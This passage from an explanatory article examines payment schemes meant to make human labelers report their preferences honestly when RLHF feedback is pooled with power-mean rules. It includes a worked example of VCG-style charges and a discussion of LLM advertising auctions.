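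They leave open whether some other payment could work for these rules and cite a general test called cycle monotonicity. The test uses closed chains of possible preferences. For each set of preferences in a chain, it measures how much a group with those preferences gains, before payments, by reporting honestly instead of reporting the previous preferences in the chain. Suitable payments exist only if the gains in every chain add up to at least zero. In the example with K and L, A loses 4 by reporting honestly in the first case and gains 2 in the second, so the sum is −2. The Nash and maximin rules therefore both fail the test when the company chooses from a fixed list of models, as it did in these experiments.

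### Charging labelers for their opinions

Park and colleagues offer a payment scheme that covers other exponents, for labelers who state the probability that they prefer each answer. Each labeler pays the amount by which their report moves the pooled opinion away from what would suit the others. The scheme assumes that a labeler's utility is the negative of the distance between their true opinion and the pooled one, minus the payment. Park and colleagues choose a different distance measure for each exponent, so that the power-mean pooling rule minimizes the total distance. This produces an ordinary VCG problem, in which honesty is optimal.

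This only helps if labelers measure distance that way. Suppose a labeler prefers the first answer with probability 0.9, one other labeler reports 0.2, and the developer pools their opinions with exponent 0. The distance that fits this exponent is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the pooled opinion to the labeler's. For exponent 1, it is the divergence from the labeler's opinion to the pooled one. The last two columns of the table add the charge to each distance, so the labeler wants the lowest total.

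| Labeler's claim | Pooled probability | Charge | Total loss if the labeler's distance fits exponent 0 | Total loss if it fits exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.716 | 0.588 |
| 0.90 (honest) | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.693 | 0.608 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.947 | 0.944 |

The charge deters the exaggerated claim of 0.99 in both cases. But if the labeler's distance fits exponent 1, the labeler does better by understating the preference as 0.83 than by reporting it honestly. Each exponent is therefore safe only for labelers whose utility matches it.

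Park and colleagues also tested five exponents, from minus infinity to infinity, in their formula for combining rewards. They combined rewards for the accuracy, coverage and coherence of summaries, and they published sample outputs. These experiments involved no misreports.

Advertising auctions give a separate reason to prefer exponent 1 when money is involved. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) let advertisers bid for influence over text that their language models write together, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A higher bid should move the output towards what the advertiser wants. The researchers find that this holds if the auction averages the models' probabilities (exponent 1), but not if it averages the logarithms of those probabilities (exponent 0).

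For example, suppose one advertiser wants three words to have probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, and another wants 0.5, 0.01 and 0.49. With equal bids, averaging the logarithms gives the first word a probability of 0.78, although both want 0.5. An advertiser who raises their bid from zero to match the other's therefore moves that word's probability away from the one they want. Dütting and colleagues assume that each advertiser's model truthfully represents what the advertiser wants, so their result concerns bids, not misreported preferences.

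All these schemes charge people for feedback, which is often impractical. Labelers expect to earn money, and they may refuse to take part if they face an unpredictable bill for disagreeing with others. Park and colleagues acknowledge that most existing RLHF systems impose no such charges, but they argue that charges are feasible where everyone has to share a single model. A government agency that regulates the model could tax labelers, or a company such as OpenAI could adjust what it pays each of them.

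The second suggestion is more realistic. Paying labelers a flat fee that doesn't depend on their own reports leaves their incentives unchanged, so a company could pay a wage and deduct the charge from it. The wage would have to cover the largest likely charge. This could work for contractors, and for business customers who already share the cost of fine-tuning, as in the setting of Sun and colleagues. But people who rate a chatbot's answers for free have no wage to deduct the charge from.
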